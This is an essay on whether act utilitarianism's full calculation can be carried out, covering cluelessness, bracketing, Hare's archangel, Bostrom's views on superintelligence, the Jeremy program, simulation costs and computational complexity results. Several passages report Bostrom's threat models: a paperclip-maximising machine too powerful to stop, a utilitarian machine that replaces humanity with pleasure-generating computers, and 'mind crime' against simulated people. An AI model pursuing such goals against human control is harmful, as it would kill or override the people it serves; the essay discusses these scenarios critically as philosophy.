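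*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* defends a similar approach using the example of a £1,000 gift to a malaria charity. The cost to the donor is a modest reason against giving, and the benefit to a child and their family is a strong reason in favour. But a child who survives may eat meat for decades, which could cause a great deal of animal suffering. The essay accepts that the donor may remain unsure what to do overall, but argues that she still has a strong reason to give, which rests on better evidence than an imaginary chain of events leading to disaster.

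A reader asked why the donor should divide up the effects this way. She could put the animals that the child will eat in one group, and the child, all other animals and everyone else in another. If she is clueless about the second group and sets it aside, the remaining effects count against the donation. DiGiovanni raises the same problem with the risk of extinction.

*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, also a competition entry, proposes that an agent should count every effect whose likelihood and value she can estimate well enough to use in a decision, and ignore everything beyond that "horizon". The essay compares this to relying on past experience. We can't prove that the world is orderly, but we can learn about it only if it is, so it makes sense to assume it is. Similarly, we have to choose something, and effects we can't estimate can't help us choose.

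This test excludes a chain of events someone has merely imagined. It is harder to apply to Greaves's example, because researchers have evidence that saving children affects family size. If the donor counts this effect, she has to judge whether a change in population would be good. If she ignores it, she leaves out something she has specific reason to think is important. Either way, she has to make the kind of judgment that bracketing was supposed to avoid.

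A more principled version considers each person separately. The agent asks whether an act makes that person better or worse off in expectation, and sets aside the people for whom she can't tell. DiGiovanni argues that this fails because small changes so easily alter who will exist in the future. Some people, or some moments of their lives, will exist only if the donation eventually backfires, and others only if it turns out well. She can be confident that the donation harms the first group and benefits the second. So one way of setting people aside favours the donation, and another counts against it.

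DiGiovanni also doubts that a reason that survives bracketing has the full moral force of saving a life. But bracketing appeals to him in more familiar cases. He thinks he may well be clueless about how his choices affect his loved ones over their whole lives, yet the near-term reason to spare one of them needless pain still seems weighty to him.

An act utilitarian can use bracketing at best as a decision procedure. Her criterion of rightness includes all the effects she sets aside when she brackets, so she can't claim that bracketing leads her to the right act, or even to the act with the highest expected value. She could say that no better procedure is available, but she would have to defend bracketing on grounds other than its total consequences.

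### Where understanding becomes too coarse

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, another competition entry, questions the third premise with a short story. Passengers travel towards a country where people's views about which acts are best for everyone are no more justified than the opposite views. Each station is a choice. Passengers should get off before the border, but nobody knows exactly where it is.

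At the first station, the passengers choose whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Those who think extinction would be bad can confidently refuse. Next, they can stop a superintelligence from trying to kill everyone. This choice is slightly harder, because the superintelligence might fail and the survivors might learn to prevent later disasters. Stopping it could then be like putting out small forest fires, which can make later fires worse. At later stations, they can stop a group of bioengineers from releasing a deadly pandemic, or prevent a nuclear first strike. People are more likely to survive these dangers, so the possible lessons matter more. Eventually, the passengers reach real choices, such as whether to try to persuade the US government to take the risks of nuclear war more seriously. Success might reduce the danger, but it might also make the government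 more suspicious of Russia and quicker to retaliate.

The story shows that total welfare can guide at least some imaginary choices, so DiGiovanni needs to explain why it cannot guide any real ones. A reader objected that the first choice is easy only because the description of the button includes its consequences. If the agent knew only that the button was labelled "guaranteed extinction", she would also have to consider whether the label was true and why someone had put it there. The superintelligence is a better example because stopping it still seems clearly right even though its attack might fail.

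DiGiovanni says our understanding is too coarse to compare expected values when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In everyday problems, different reasonable choices usually lead to the same answer. He thinks they don't when we try to promote everyone's welfare for all time, and he points out that people who try this have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions.

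This is a sensible test, but it has to be applied to one pair of acts at a time. Being unable to find the exact border between pairs we can compare and pairs we can't doesn't show that every real choice is between acts we can't compare, or that any is between acts we can. DiGiovanni thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims to have found a real pair of acts that we can compare. An act utilitarian could reasonably reply that DiGiovanni bears the burden too, since his conclusion covers every choice anyone now faces.

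When a reader asked whether people would remain clueless forever, DiGiovanni said that we could plausibly compare some acts if we had much more evidence and better models of the cosmos, although he thinks both would be very hard to get.

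## The view that a superintelligence could do the calculation

R. M. Hare's archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so it might have the evidence and models that DiGiovanni thinks we lack. It favours nobody, including itself, and it needs no rules about promises or lying because it can work out how each act would affect everyone and pick the best one.

Hare explained why people do need rules by distinguishing two ways of assessing a principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. A principle's observance utility is the good that comes from people doing what it requires, and its acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes from their intending to do so. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might have a higher observance utility than a plain ban. But people who want affairs easily persuade themselves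 that a marriage is over, so the ban may have the higher acceptance utility.

This gap comes from ignorance and self-deception, and an archangel suffers from neither. It could adopt a separate principle for every situation, and following these principles would amount to choosing the best act each time. It would decide about Ruth's 200 promises without mistakes or delay.

Bernard Williams objected that a person can't combine Hare's two levels of moral thinking, because someone who sees breaking a promise as shameful can't at the same time see her shame as a mere means to the best overall outcome. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the general principles of war all at once. Even if Williams is right about people, his objection doesn't apply to an archangel, which thinks at only one level.

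Whether the archangel can find the right act depends on how much it knows. Hare gave it superhuman knowledge, while Moral Apologetics' *Summary of John Hare's God's Call (Part 3)*, on a book by Hare's son, describes its information as complete. An archangel with complete information could, by definition, find the right act, but a real machine might know far more than any human and still not know enough.

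### Bostrom's claim

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom says that if ethical questions have correct answers that we can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately than humans. He also says that in policy and long-term planning, it would outperform us at understanding "which policies would lead to which results" and at finding the most effective means to a given aim.

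Bostrom concludes that we could delegate many investigations and decisions to a superintelligence. For example, people unsure how to evaluate some possible outcomes could ask it to estimate how they would have evaluated them if they had thought for a very long time and had better memories and more intelligence.

Bostrom only compares a superintelligence with humans. He doesn't claim that it could find the act with the best total consequences, which is what act utilitarianism requires. His comparison is also nearly true by definition, since long-term planning is presumably one of the fields in which a superintelligence vastly outperforms the best human minds. But if the best humans are hardly better than chance at something, a machine could be vastly better than them and still be bad at it.

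By the earlier estimate, someone who saves a life has a 50.0009% chance of having chosen the better act. If a superintelligence could raise this to 51%, its advantage over guessing would be more than a thousand times ours, but it would still choose the worse act 49 times in 100.

That 51% would matter a great deal to a utilitarian who goes by expected value. If the hidden effects are worth 45,000 lives one way or the other, the recommended act is worth 0.51 × 45,000 − 0.49 × 45,000 = 900 lives more than the alternative. It would therefore make sense to follow the machine's advice even when it recommended leaving someone to die, which is uncomfortable for anyone who can't check its reasoning. So the comparative claim could be important even if the stronger one is false, provided that greater intelligence gives some advantage over such long periods. Whether it does depends on evidence about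 prediction.

### An ideal to approximate

*Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's book on the dangers of building a superintelligence, rejects the stronger claim as far as exact calculation goes. Bostrom writes that an act has too many possible outcomes for a real agent to calculate its expected utility exactly. We can't even list the possible states of anything much more complicated than noughts and crosses. He treats the calculation as an ideal that a machine might approximate more closely as it becomes more intelligent.

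In an endnote, Bostrom describes two difficulties that greater speed would not remove. The first is the regress that Ruth faces when she decides how long to spend deciding. A machine that had to evaluate each step of its own thinking as an act could never start. Bostrom concludes that the machine must limit the number of acts it explicitly evaluates and rely on a quicker process to select which ones to consider. It could improve this process over time, but there would always be a chance that it overlooked the best act.

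The machine also needs a range of possible worlds to assign probabilities to. If nineteenth-century scientists had drawn up this range using the physics they knew, they would probably have left out curved space and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. Bostrom thinks we are probably overlooking other possibilities in the same way, and suggests building a machine that can add to the range as it learns. Such a machine might conceive of far more outcomes than we have, but it would still face DiGiovanni's problem of unawareness, because it couldn't check its list against the outcomes it had missed.

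### Setting the first goal

Even an excellent predictor needs a goal. Bostrom stresses in his 2003 paper that the designers of a superintelligence would have to choose its original goal, and that a great deal depends on this choice because the machine might become too powerful for anyone to stop. If its only goal were to make paperclips, it could trace consequences as well as an archangel and use this ability to turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It wouldn't switch to a better goal later, because it would judge the switch by how many paperclips would result.

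In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, a blog post about Bostrom's book, the mathematician Häggström (2014) raises the possibility that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and start to act on it. He guesses that this is false but points out that nobody has proved it false. If it were true, AI designers would have less to worry about, though they would be unwise to count on it.

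In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a proposal he calls "moral rightness", which is to give a machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is. The proposal is attractive because it spares us from choosing an ethical theory ourselves, and we might easily choose the wrong one. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong.

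Even designers who correctly chose hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, would have many more questions to answer, such as whether pleasure can cancel out pain, whether two identical copies of a brain feel twice as much pleasure as one, and what to do about tiny chances of enormous pleasures. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any of these could be catastrophic. He suggests we defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, since its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics.

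He compares moral rightness with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. Moral rightness avoids the rules that Yudkowsky's plan needs about whose wishes count and how far they must agree. It would also direct the machine towards right action even if people's idealised wishes turned out to be odious.

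As the machine became more intelligent, it could get better at understanding what rightness is and working out which acts are right. However, philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means, and a machine that acted on a mistaken account could do terrible things. There may also be no moral truths for it to find, in which case Bostrom suggests it could shut itself down.

Even a machine that did the calculation correctly might be dangerous. If it correctly concluded that act utilitarianism is true and that only pleasure and suffering count, it might convert everything within reach into computers that generate pleasant experiences as efficiently as possible. Human brains aren't an efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die. Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for people and animals and let the machine have the other hundred billion galaxies. He says someone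 can prefer this while still giving great weight to morality.

Häggström disputes this. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so he thinks other galaxies are irrelevant to whether the choice is right. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which by this standard would be far worse than anything anyone has ever done. Pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion people are still alive. An act utilitarian has to accept this argument, although Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference.

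The example also suggests that a powerful agent may need less foresight than a weak one. The man who helps an old lady across the road changes who meets whom for centuries and has no control over the results. A machine that replaced everybody with identical pleasant computations wouldn't have to predict who met whom, because no people would remain. It would still have to compare this future with others, but a rough comparison might be enough if the gap were as large as that between 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁵.

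### Jeremy

Most choices involve people whose lives will continue, so an agent has to predict how those lives will go. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an early program that gives advice based on hedonistic act utilitarianism. Jeremy shows how little of the utilitarian calculation a machine can do without predictions about people's lives.

The user types in an act and the name of a person it affects, then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for that person and how likely that result is. She does the same for everyone else affected and for every other act she is considering. Jeremy converts "very pleasurable" to 2, "somewhat pleasurable" to 1, and so on down to −2 for "very displeasurable", and converts "very likely" to 0.8, "somewhat likely" to 0.5 and "not very likely" to 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each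 person, adds up the products for each act, and displays the act with the highest total, or several acts if they tie.

The man who meets the old lady in the rain might enter these estimates:

| Act | Person | Pleasure | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help her | Old lady | 1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Help her | Himself | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Walk past | Old lady | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Walk past | Himself | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

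Helping comes to +0.3 and walking past to −0.5, so Jeremy would recommend helping. The user has listed the acts, predicted their effects and estimated how each person would feel, while Jeremy has multiplied, added and found the larger total. If the user forgets the old lady's sister, the calculation omits her too, and Jeremy can't add the option of lending the old lady an umbrella if the user hasn't listed it.

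The scale is also very coarse. It doesn't separately account for how long a feeling lasts, and its lowest score is −2. If an act is very likely to put one person in agony and to please three others slightly, Jeremy gives it −1.6 + 3 × 0.8 = +0.8.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow act utilitarianism at least as well as people, and perhaps better, if they have the same data people would need. An ideal version of Jeremy would calculate strictly instead of estimating, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible act. A piece from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites their work and goes further, claiming that a machine would compute utility more reliably and impartially than any human.

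This is true of the arithmetic, which even a pocket calculator does better than most people. It is less clear that Jeremy makes its users impartial, because someone who is biased towards herself, like Ruth, can enter estimates that reflect her bias.

Anderson and colleagues went on to build a medical adviser that weighs several duties. They turned to other theories because most ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism conflicts with our intuitions, for example by allowing someone to kill one person to save five, not because a machine would lack foresight. The adviser still asks a human for the facts. They point out that obtaining data is a problem for AI in general, and that a program which only gives advice can ask its user for what it needs. However, no user could tell a machine how an act will affect people born a thousand years from now.

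### Simulating everyone

A machine might try to find this out by simulating those people. *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) considers whether advanced civilisations might run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and estimates how much computation that could take. Bostrom assumes that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He multiplies this by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and gets roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the whole mental history of humanity. The product is about ten times higher than that, but this makes no difference to his argument. He thinks a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could simulate all of that history in far less than a second.

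We can use the same method for the future. At 130 million births a year, about 325 billion people will be born in the next 2,500 years. If each lives for 80 years, simulating their minds would take about 10³⁸ operations at Bostrom's higher figure for the brain. The planet-sized computer could do this in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

But this is only one future, and an agent needs at least one for each possible act, and many more if it is uncertain about what will happen. Suppose the future depends on several yes-or-no questions that the agent can't answer in advance, such as whether a treaty passes or a virus mutates, and that each answer will soon affect nearly everything else. Two questions give four possible futures, and k questions give 2ᵏ.

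| Open questions | Possible futures | Time to simulate them all for one act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 10 | About 1,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 40 | About 10¹² | 3.5 years |
| 70 | About 10²¹ | 3.7 billion years |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 4 billion billion years |

Every thirty extra yes-or-no questions multiply the calculation time by about a billion, so a computer a billion times faster could handle only thirty more in the same time. A single conception accounts for nearly all of these, because with 200 million sperm it has about as many possible results as 28 such questions. The number of possible acts also adds to the work. Dr Jill has about 288 million pairs of drugs to choose from, and simulating only 1,000 futures for each pair would take the computer eleven months.

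An agent can get a good estimate of expected value by simulating a random sample of possible futures and averaging their values, much as a pollster questions a few thousand voters rather than the whole electorate. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether saving one life does more expected good than not saving it, and the difference between the two futures typically varies by 45,000 lives. To reduce the error in its estimate to half a life, the agent needs to simulate (45,000 / 0.5)², or about 8 billion, pairs of futures. The planet-sized computer could do this in about 19 days. Sampling therefore makes the calculation feasible, though still very large, as long as the model produces each kind of future with the right probability.

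Bostrom's estimates don't show whether any model could do that, because his simulations only have to convince the people inside them. He thinks it would be infeasible to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics, but the simulator can leave out most microscopic details and fill them in when someone looks. A predictor has to get the probabilities right for real people, and which children they have can depend on a delay at a bus stop. If it makes up the details, it may produce a believable history that doesn't match ours, and averaging 16 billion such histories would not correct an error they all share.

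### Mind crime

A detailed simulation raises another problem for a utilitarian, because the simulated people might have feelings. In his paper on simulations, Bostrom assumes they would, and argues that we could be simulated ourselves. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, he calls wrongs that take place inside a machine's own processes "mind crime."

For example, a superintelligence might create trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, put them in artificial surroundings, study how they react and destroy them when they are no longer useful. Bostrom says that if simulated humans matter as much as we do, this could be equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any in history. He doesn't think creating such simulations is always wrong, because much depends on what the simulated humans' lives are like.

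A machine could do this without intending to create anyone. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares models of people with models of an aeroplane. A rough model of a plane needs only its shape, mass and engine power. Engineers need a model that also covers airflow over the wings and the forces on the fan blades, and as its predictions improve, running it becomes more like simulating a flight. Similarly, the best model of how someone will behave may work so much like a human mind that it is conscious.

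Arbital points out that harm is possible as long as the model is a person, whether or not it is the same person as its subject. Even trivial tasks could lead a sufficiently powerful machine to model minds, since understanding the instructions for a toaster oven means working out what their writer meant.

An act utilitarian counts a simulated person's welfare the same as anyone else's. A machine that ran 16 billion futures to decide whether to save one life would have simulated about 5 × 10²¹ people. If they were conscious, their welfare would matter far more than that one life. Running the calculation might be the best or worst thing the machine ever did, depending on whether their lives were good or bad on average. The machine would have to put simulated people through centuries of misery to discover by this method that an act would lead to them.

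A superintelligence could reduce the risk by using simpler models. Demographers forecast births without modelling anyone's thoughts, and nobody worries that their models have feelings. But such models can't predict which couple will meet because a stranger stopped at the kerb. The more a prediction depends on what particular people will think and do, the harder it may be to make without modelling their minds.

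In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also suggests that the machine could make amends to simulated people who have suffered by saving them to a file and running them again later under better conditions. This would add good experiences to the total but would not remove the bad ones.

It would be better for the machine to avoid causing suffering in its simulations. Bostrom argues that a machine following Yudkowsky's plan wouldn't needlessly run simulations full of suffering if it estimated that humanity's idealised wishes would condemn them. A utilitarian machine could likewise estimate how much the simulated people would suffer and whether the information gained would justify that suffering. It would have to do so with a simpler model, without any results from the detailed one.

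## The view that no computer could do the full calculation

Jeremy takes ten times as long to compare ten times as many acts. The piece from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes this way of following act utilitarianism as "consistent, complete and practical". That description is fair for the work Jeremy does, but the work it leaves to its user can grow so quickly that a faster computer hardly helps.

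Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser raised the worry in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) that a machine that tried to evaluate all of an act's effects before acting might never act, because those effects have no natural end. Brundage argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that building ethical principles into a machine can't guarantee that it will behave well, because computing power is limited and the world is complicated. Stenseke made the worry more exact in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) by collecting results from computer science about how many steps each part of the calculation takes, and concluded that a perfect moral machine is impossible.

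### How quickly the work grows

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. It counts steps instead of seconds so that the results don't depend on which computer is used.

Stenseke introduces the idea with a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient she likes has to consider each one once, so 1,000 ingredients take 1,000 steps. But she may like sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple separately and hate them together. To be sure of getting the best salad, she has to consider every combination. Each new ingredient doubles the number of combinations, because it can go into any of the existing salads or stay out, so n ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads. With 30 ingredients there are just over a billion, and imagining one a second would take her 34 years. If she could imagine a billion a second, 60 ingredients would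 still take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years, which is the figure for one salad a second.)

A problem of size n is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². This is only a rough guide to what is practical. A problem counts as tractable even if the algorithm takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is too slow to be useful. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is practical if n is never more than five.

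Some problems have solutions that are quick to check but seem slow to find. For example, checking a school timetable for clashes is quick, but finding a timetable with no clashes may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, although nobody has proved it.

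### Choosing with an oracle

Stenseke begins by making the utilitarian's problem as easy as possible. He gives the agent an oracle, which in complexity theory is an imagined device that answers a given kind of question in one step. She can name any act and the oracle gives her its total value, so she does not have to predict anything or measure anyone's welfare. She asks about each act in turn and remembers the best so far, so n acts take n calls to the oracle. If the oracle gives several kinds of value separately and she only has to add them up, the problem is still tractable.

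But people rarely do only one thing. Suppose Dr Jill can give her patient any combination of four treatments. She can't just add up their separate values, because two drugs that each help may be dangerous together. She has to ask about 4 single treatments, 6 pairs, 4 sets of three and 1 set of four, which makes 15 calls. Order may matter too, since an anaesthetic is useful only if given before the operation. If each order counts as a different plan, she has 4 plans with one treatment, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with four, or 64 in total.

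In general, the number of ordered plans with n acts is

Σₖ n! / (n − k)!, for k from 1 to n

where n! (n factorial) means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The total is always about 2.718 times n!. In the table, the oracle answers a billion questions a second.

| Available acts | Calls to choose one act | Calls to choose a combination | Calls if order matters | Time if order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 | Under a millionth of a second |
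| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9.9 million | 0.01 seconds |
| 15 | 15 | 32,767 | 3.6 × 10¹² | 59 minutes |
| 20 | 20 | About 1 million | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 210 years |
| 25 | 25 | About 34 million | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 billion years |

An oracle a million times faster could handle twenty acts in under two hours, but twenty-five would take it over 1,300 years. Even if Bostrom's planet-sized computer could make each call in a single operation, it would need 26 days for forty acts and 10 million years for forty-five. The times grow this quickly because plans can be any length. If Dr Jill never gives more than two treatments, n available treatments allow only n² ordered plans, or 400 when n is twenty.

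An act utilitarian might object that her theory judges acts rather than plans, but judging one act at a time still requires a search through later steps. V(a) already includes the results of whatever the agent will do later, so Dr Jill could query the oracle about each possible next step, take the best one and repeat. With twenty treatments, this needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 calls. But to compute the value of starting with the anaesthetic, the oracle must determine whether she will go on to operate, which depends on its answer to her next query. The oracle therefore has to search through the later steps itself, and the count of 210 calls doesn't include that work.

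She could also treat each combination of drugs as a single act. Choosing would then take only one call per act, but the number of possible combinations of her 24,000 drugs has more than 7,000 digits, even before she considers doses.

### Working out the probabilities

Real agents have no oracle, so they have to work out what an act would probably lead to. Stenseke considers an agent that does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the events that directly influence it. His example uses eight yes-or-no variables to describe a runaway trolley. A public holiday affects how many operators are at work. The holiday, the rain and staffing affect whether the operators are stressed, which affects whether a trolley runs away, and so on up to whether someone pulls a lever and which people the trolley will hit.

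Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 possible combinations, so a complete table would need 255 separate probabilities (the last follows from the rest). The network needs only 22, because each variable depends directly on at most three others. The agent can use it to predict the effects of pulling the lever or to infer the likely causes of an accident.

However, a compact description doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Suppose a treaty has 100 optional clauses, and chance decides whether each one is in the final draft. Each country will sign if the draft meets at least one of its three demands, such as "clause 4 is in", "clause 9 is out" or "clause 52 is in". The treaty passes only if every country signs. The network is easy to draw, with arrows from clauses to countries and from countries to the result, and any given draft is easy to check. But working out whether the probability of passing is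 above zero means working out whether any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible drafts satisfies every country.

Deciding whether such a draft exists is an NP-complete problem, which means that it is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check. A machine that could quickly find the exact probability of any event in any Bayesian network could also quickly solve this problem, by checking whether the treaty's probability is zero. Finding exact probabilities in these networks is therefore NP-hard.

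A rough answer isn't always easier to get than an exact one. An estimate guaranteed to be within 10% of the true probability must be zero if no draft passes and above zero if any does, so it also settles whether any draft passes. If the agent will accept any estimate within 0.1 of the true probability, she can estimate the treaty's chances by generating random drafts and counting how many pass. But if she learns that the treaty has passed and wants to estimate the probability that it contains clause 4, she can use only the random drafts that pass, and there may be almost none.

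No shortcut is likely to solve this in general. If a method always gave her that probability with an error of less than one half, she could use it to decide whether to include clause 4, then clause 5, and so on until she had a complete draft that worked. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating probabilities in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard.

This matters for the plan to simulate a random sample of futures, because the machine must start from a present that fits its evidence. Running the model forwards from there is comparatively easy, but it may be very hard to find the hidden conditions that would explain everything the machine has observed.

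Sampling is also slow when the agent cares about very small changes in probability. Mogensen's donor has to consider whether bed nets change the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁶. If that risk is around 10%, detecting that change by comparing separate random samples takes roughly 10³¹ simulated futures. If the planet-sized computer simulated each future in a ten-thousandth of a second, it would need about 30 billion billion years.

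Some networks are much easier. In a chain of 1,000 yes-or-no events where each depends only on the one before, a computer needs about four multiplications per event, or about 4,000 in total, instead of checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Approximation also becomes tractable if none of the probabilities in the network is extreme. But Stenseke warns that a network with a convenient shape may not describe the real causes.

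This restriction is serious for act utilitarians, because an accurate diagram of the effects of stopping at the kerb would be densely connected. A machine could remove the weak connections and calculate with the rest, but it would then leave out the changes in who is born. That omission could be defended only by arguing, as Greaves does, that these effects give no reason to prefer either act.

### Planning with hidden information

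An agent who acts more than once can learn as she goes, which makes planning harder. Suppose Dr Jill treats a patient for ten days. Each day she gives a drug or waits, and then a test comes back positive or negative. Her best choice today depends on what she would do after each result. A complete plan needs one instruction for the first day, two for the second (one for each result), four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth, or 1,023 in total. Each instruction has two options, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, a number with 308 digits.

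Computer scientists describe problems like hers as partially observable Markov decision processes. The world is in one of several states that the agent can't see directly. Each act has some chance of moving the world to another state, produces some amount of reward and gives the agent a clue about the current state. Stenseke thinks this is a good model of many moral decisions, because it lets an agent choose an act partly for what she will learn from it.

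If the number of steps is limited, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts think PSPACE-complete problems are harder than the treaty problem. Anyone can quickly check whether a draft treaty meets each country's demands, but Dr Jill's plan may be too long to write down. The calculation needs only a reasonable amount of memory because the computer can follow one series of test results at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but there are a vast number of series to follow.

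Even approximate planning can be this hard. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has more children than babysitters and wants to assign the babysitters to minimise mischief. Children's behaviour can change while nobody is watching them, so the manager has to keep track of them all. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that problems with this structure are at least as hard as PSPACE-complete problems, even when the manager knows exactly what each child will do. Telling whether the best plan achieves anything at all is just as hard, which rules out a guaranteed approximation.

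With no time limit, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. The best-known undecidable problem is predicting whether a computer program will ever stop. If some program H could always predict this correctly, someone could write a second program that uses H to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. It would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong either way. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program like H can exist.

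Suppose a utilitarian donor can either buy one meal today or give the money to a trust that will provide a meal every year, forever, once a certain program stops. The better gift depends on whether the program ever stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. If the donor cares only about the next thousand years, a computer can in principle find the answer by running the program for as many steps as it would complete in that time.

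Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 2003 that planning under partial observation has the same difficulty. An agent who can't see the state of the world keeps track of it with probabilities. A probability can have any number of decimal places, so a few probabilities can hold as much information as a computer's memory, and each act changes their digits much as a step in a program changes the memory.

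An agent who gives less weight to welfare the later it occurs can avoid most of this problem. She can ignore everything after a late enough date and still get as close as she likes to the best plan. The formula for V(a) gives welfare the same weight whenever it occurs, so an agent who follows it can't do this. But a yearly chance that a benefit disappears can have much the same effect as discounting, provided the benefit doesn't grow fast enough to offset the risk. Undecidability is therefore most serious for an agent who expects her influence to last forever.

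### Judging a finished plan

A more limited task for a machine is to check a plan that people have already made. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) studies how hard this is under several ethical principles. In its model, the machine has complete information about the situation and about what each act would do, and somebody has assigned a number to each act and each fact.

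The trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people to one, illustrates the model. Each living person counts as +1 and each dead person as −1. If the agent pulls the lever, the total is 5 − 1 = +4, and if she does nothing, it is 1 − 5 = −4. Only two final situations are possible, so it is easy to see that the utilitarian principle requires her to pull it.

Longer plans are harder to check because a plan satisfies the utilitarian principle only if no other plan leads to a better final situation. Suppose a robot in a burning building can press a button to save one person. It can also save a second person by opening a door, but it must first solve a sliding-block puzzle that may have no solution. The plan "press the button" is permissible exactly when the puzzle can't be solved, so checking even this short plan requires determining whether a solution exists. Lindner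 and colleagues used this kind of construction to prove that checking plans by the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, even without uncertainty.

A rule against causing harm was easier to check, but still intractable. Under the version studied, a plan is wrong if it ends with a harm that the agent could have prevented by leaving out some of the steps. A plan with twenty steps has about a million combinations of steps that could be left out. A critic who points to the right combination can quickly prove that the plan is wrong, but proving that no such combination exists may take a very long search.

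Under a duty-based principle that forbids only acts that are bad in themselves, the machine reads the number assigned to each act, which takes time proportional to the length of the plan. The principle permits pulling the lever, which has a value of 0, but forbids pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, which has a value of −1. The check is quick because a person has already made the moral judgments behind these numbers.

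An earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005), found no such advantage for duties. Reynolds defined a condition that an act must meet under each of several theories and calculated how long a computer would take to test it. Reynolds found consequentialism and duty-based ethics equally complex, and only a strategy he calls hedonism simpler. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that both of the harder theories can require exponential time, which conflicts with later work by Lindner's group. But the results may be compatible, because the difficulty of following a duty depends on how much of the judgment somebody has already built into it.

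Stenseke and Balkenius also ran an experiment in which simulated agents made 300 decisions in ten recurring situations. Each act had a fixed value between −40 and +40, which the agents didn't know at first. One agent tried every act in a situation and then compared all the results each time the situation came up again. A second settled for the first act with a positive value, which was much faster but led to worse results. A third also tried every act but then stored the best one as a rule. It did as well as the first agent in a twentieth of the computing time.

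The third agent's rules work like Mill's almanac. But the simulated situations repeated exactly, and the agent learned which acts were worth −40 by doing them. It also saw the full value of every act immediately, which nobody can do with a promise.

### Worst cases and exact answers

Most of these results are about finding the best answer in the hardest possible cases. Easier cases are common, and a utilitarian may not need the best answer to do a great deal of good.

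Suppose the benefit of each of Dr Jill's twenty treatments depends on which others the patient has already had, but not on their order. She can then find the best order for each pair of treatments, use those results to find the best order for each set of three, and so on, instead of comparing every sequence. This takes about 10 million calls to the oracle, so she would have her answer in a hundredth of a second instead of 210 years.

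Approximation can help just as much. A foundation might have £10 million to divide among hundreds of projects that don't affect one another. Finding the best set of projects is NP-hard, because their costs may not add up neatly to the budget. But if no project costs more than £100,000, the foundation can fund them in descending order of benefit per pound until the next one doesn't fit, and lose at most about 1% of the greatest possible benefit.

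Dr Jill could even ask the oracle about plans picked at random. If she tries 1,000 of the 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one is among the best 1%. That may not be good enough, since the best 1% contains 66 million billion plans, and perhaps only one exact sequence would cure the patient. Stenseke similarly warns that the best quick approximation might be worth only 50 when the best solution is worth 100.

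He concentrates on exact solutions partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough. Act utilitarians can answer that an agent should keep searching for a better plan as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the time the search takes. She will have to estimate the improvement, but she doesn't need a further moral principle to decide when to stop.

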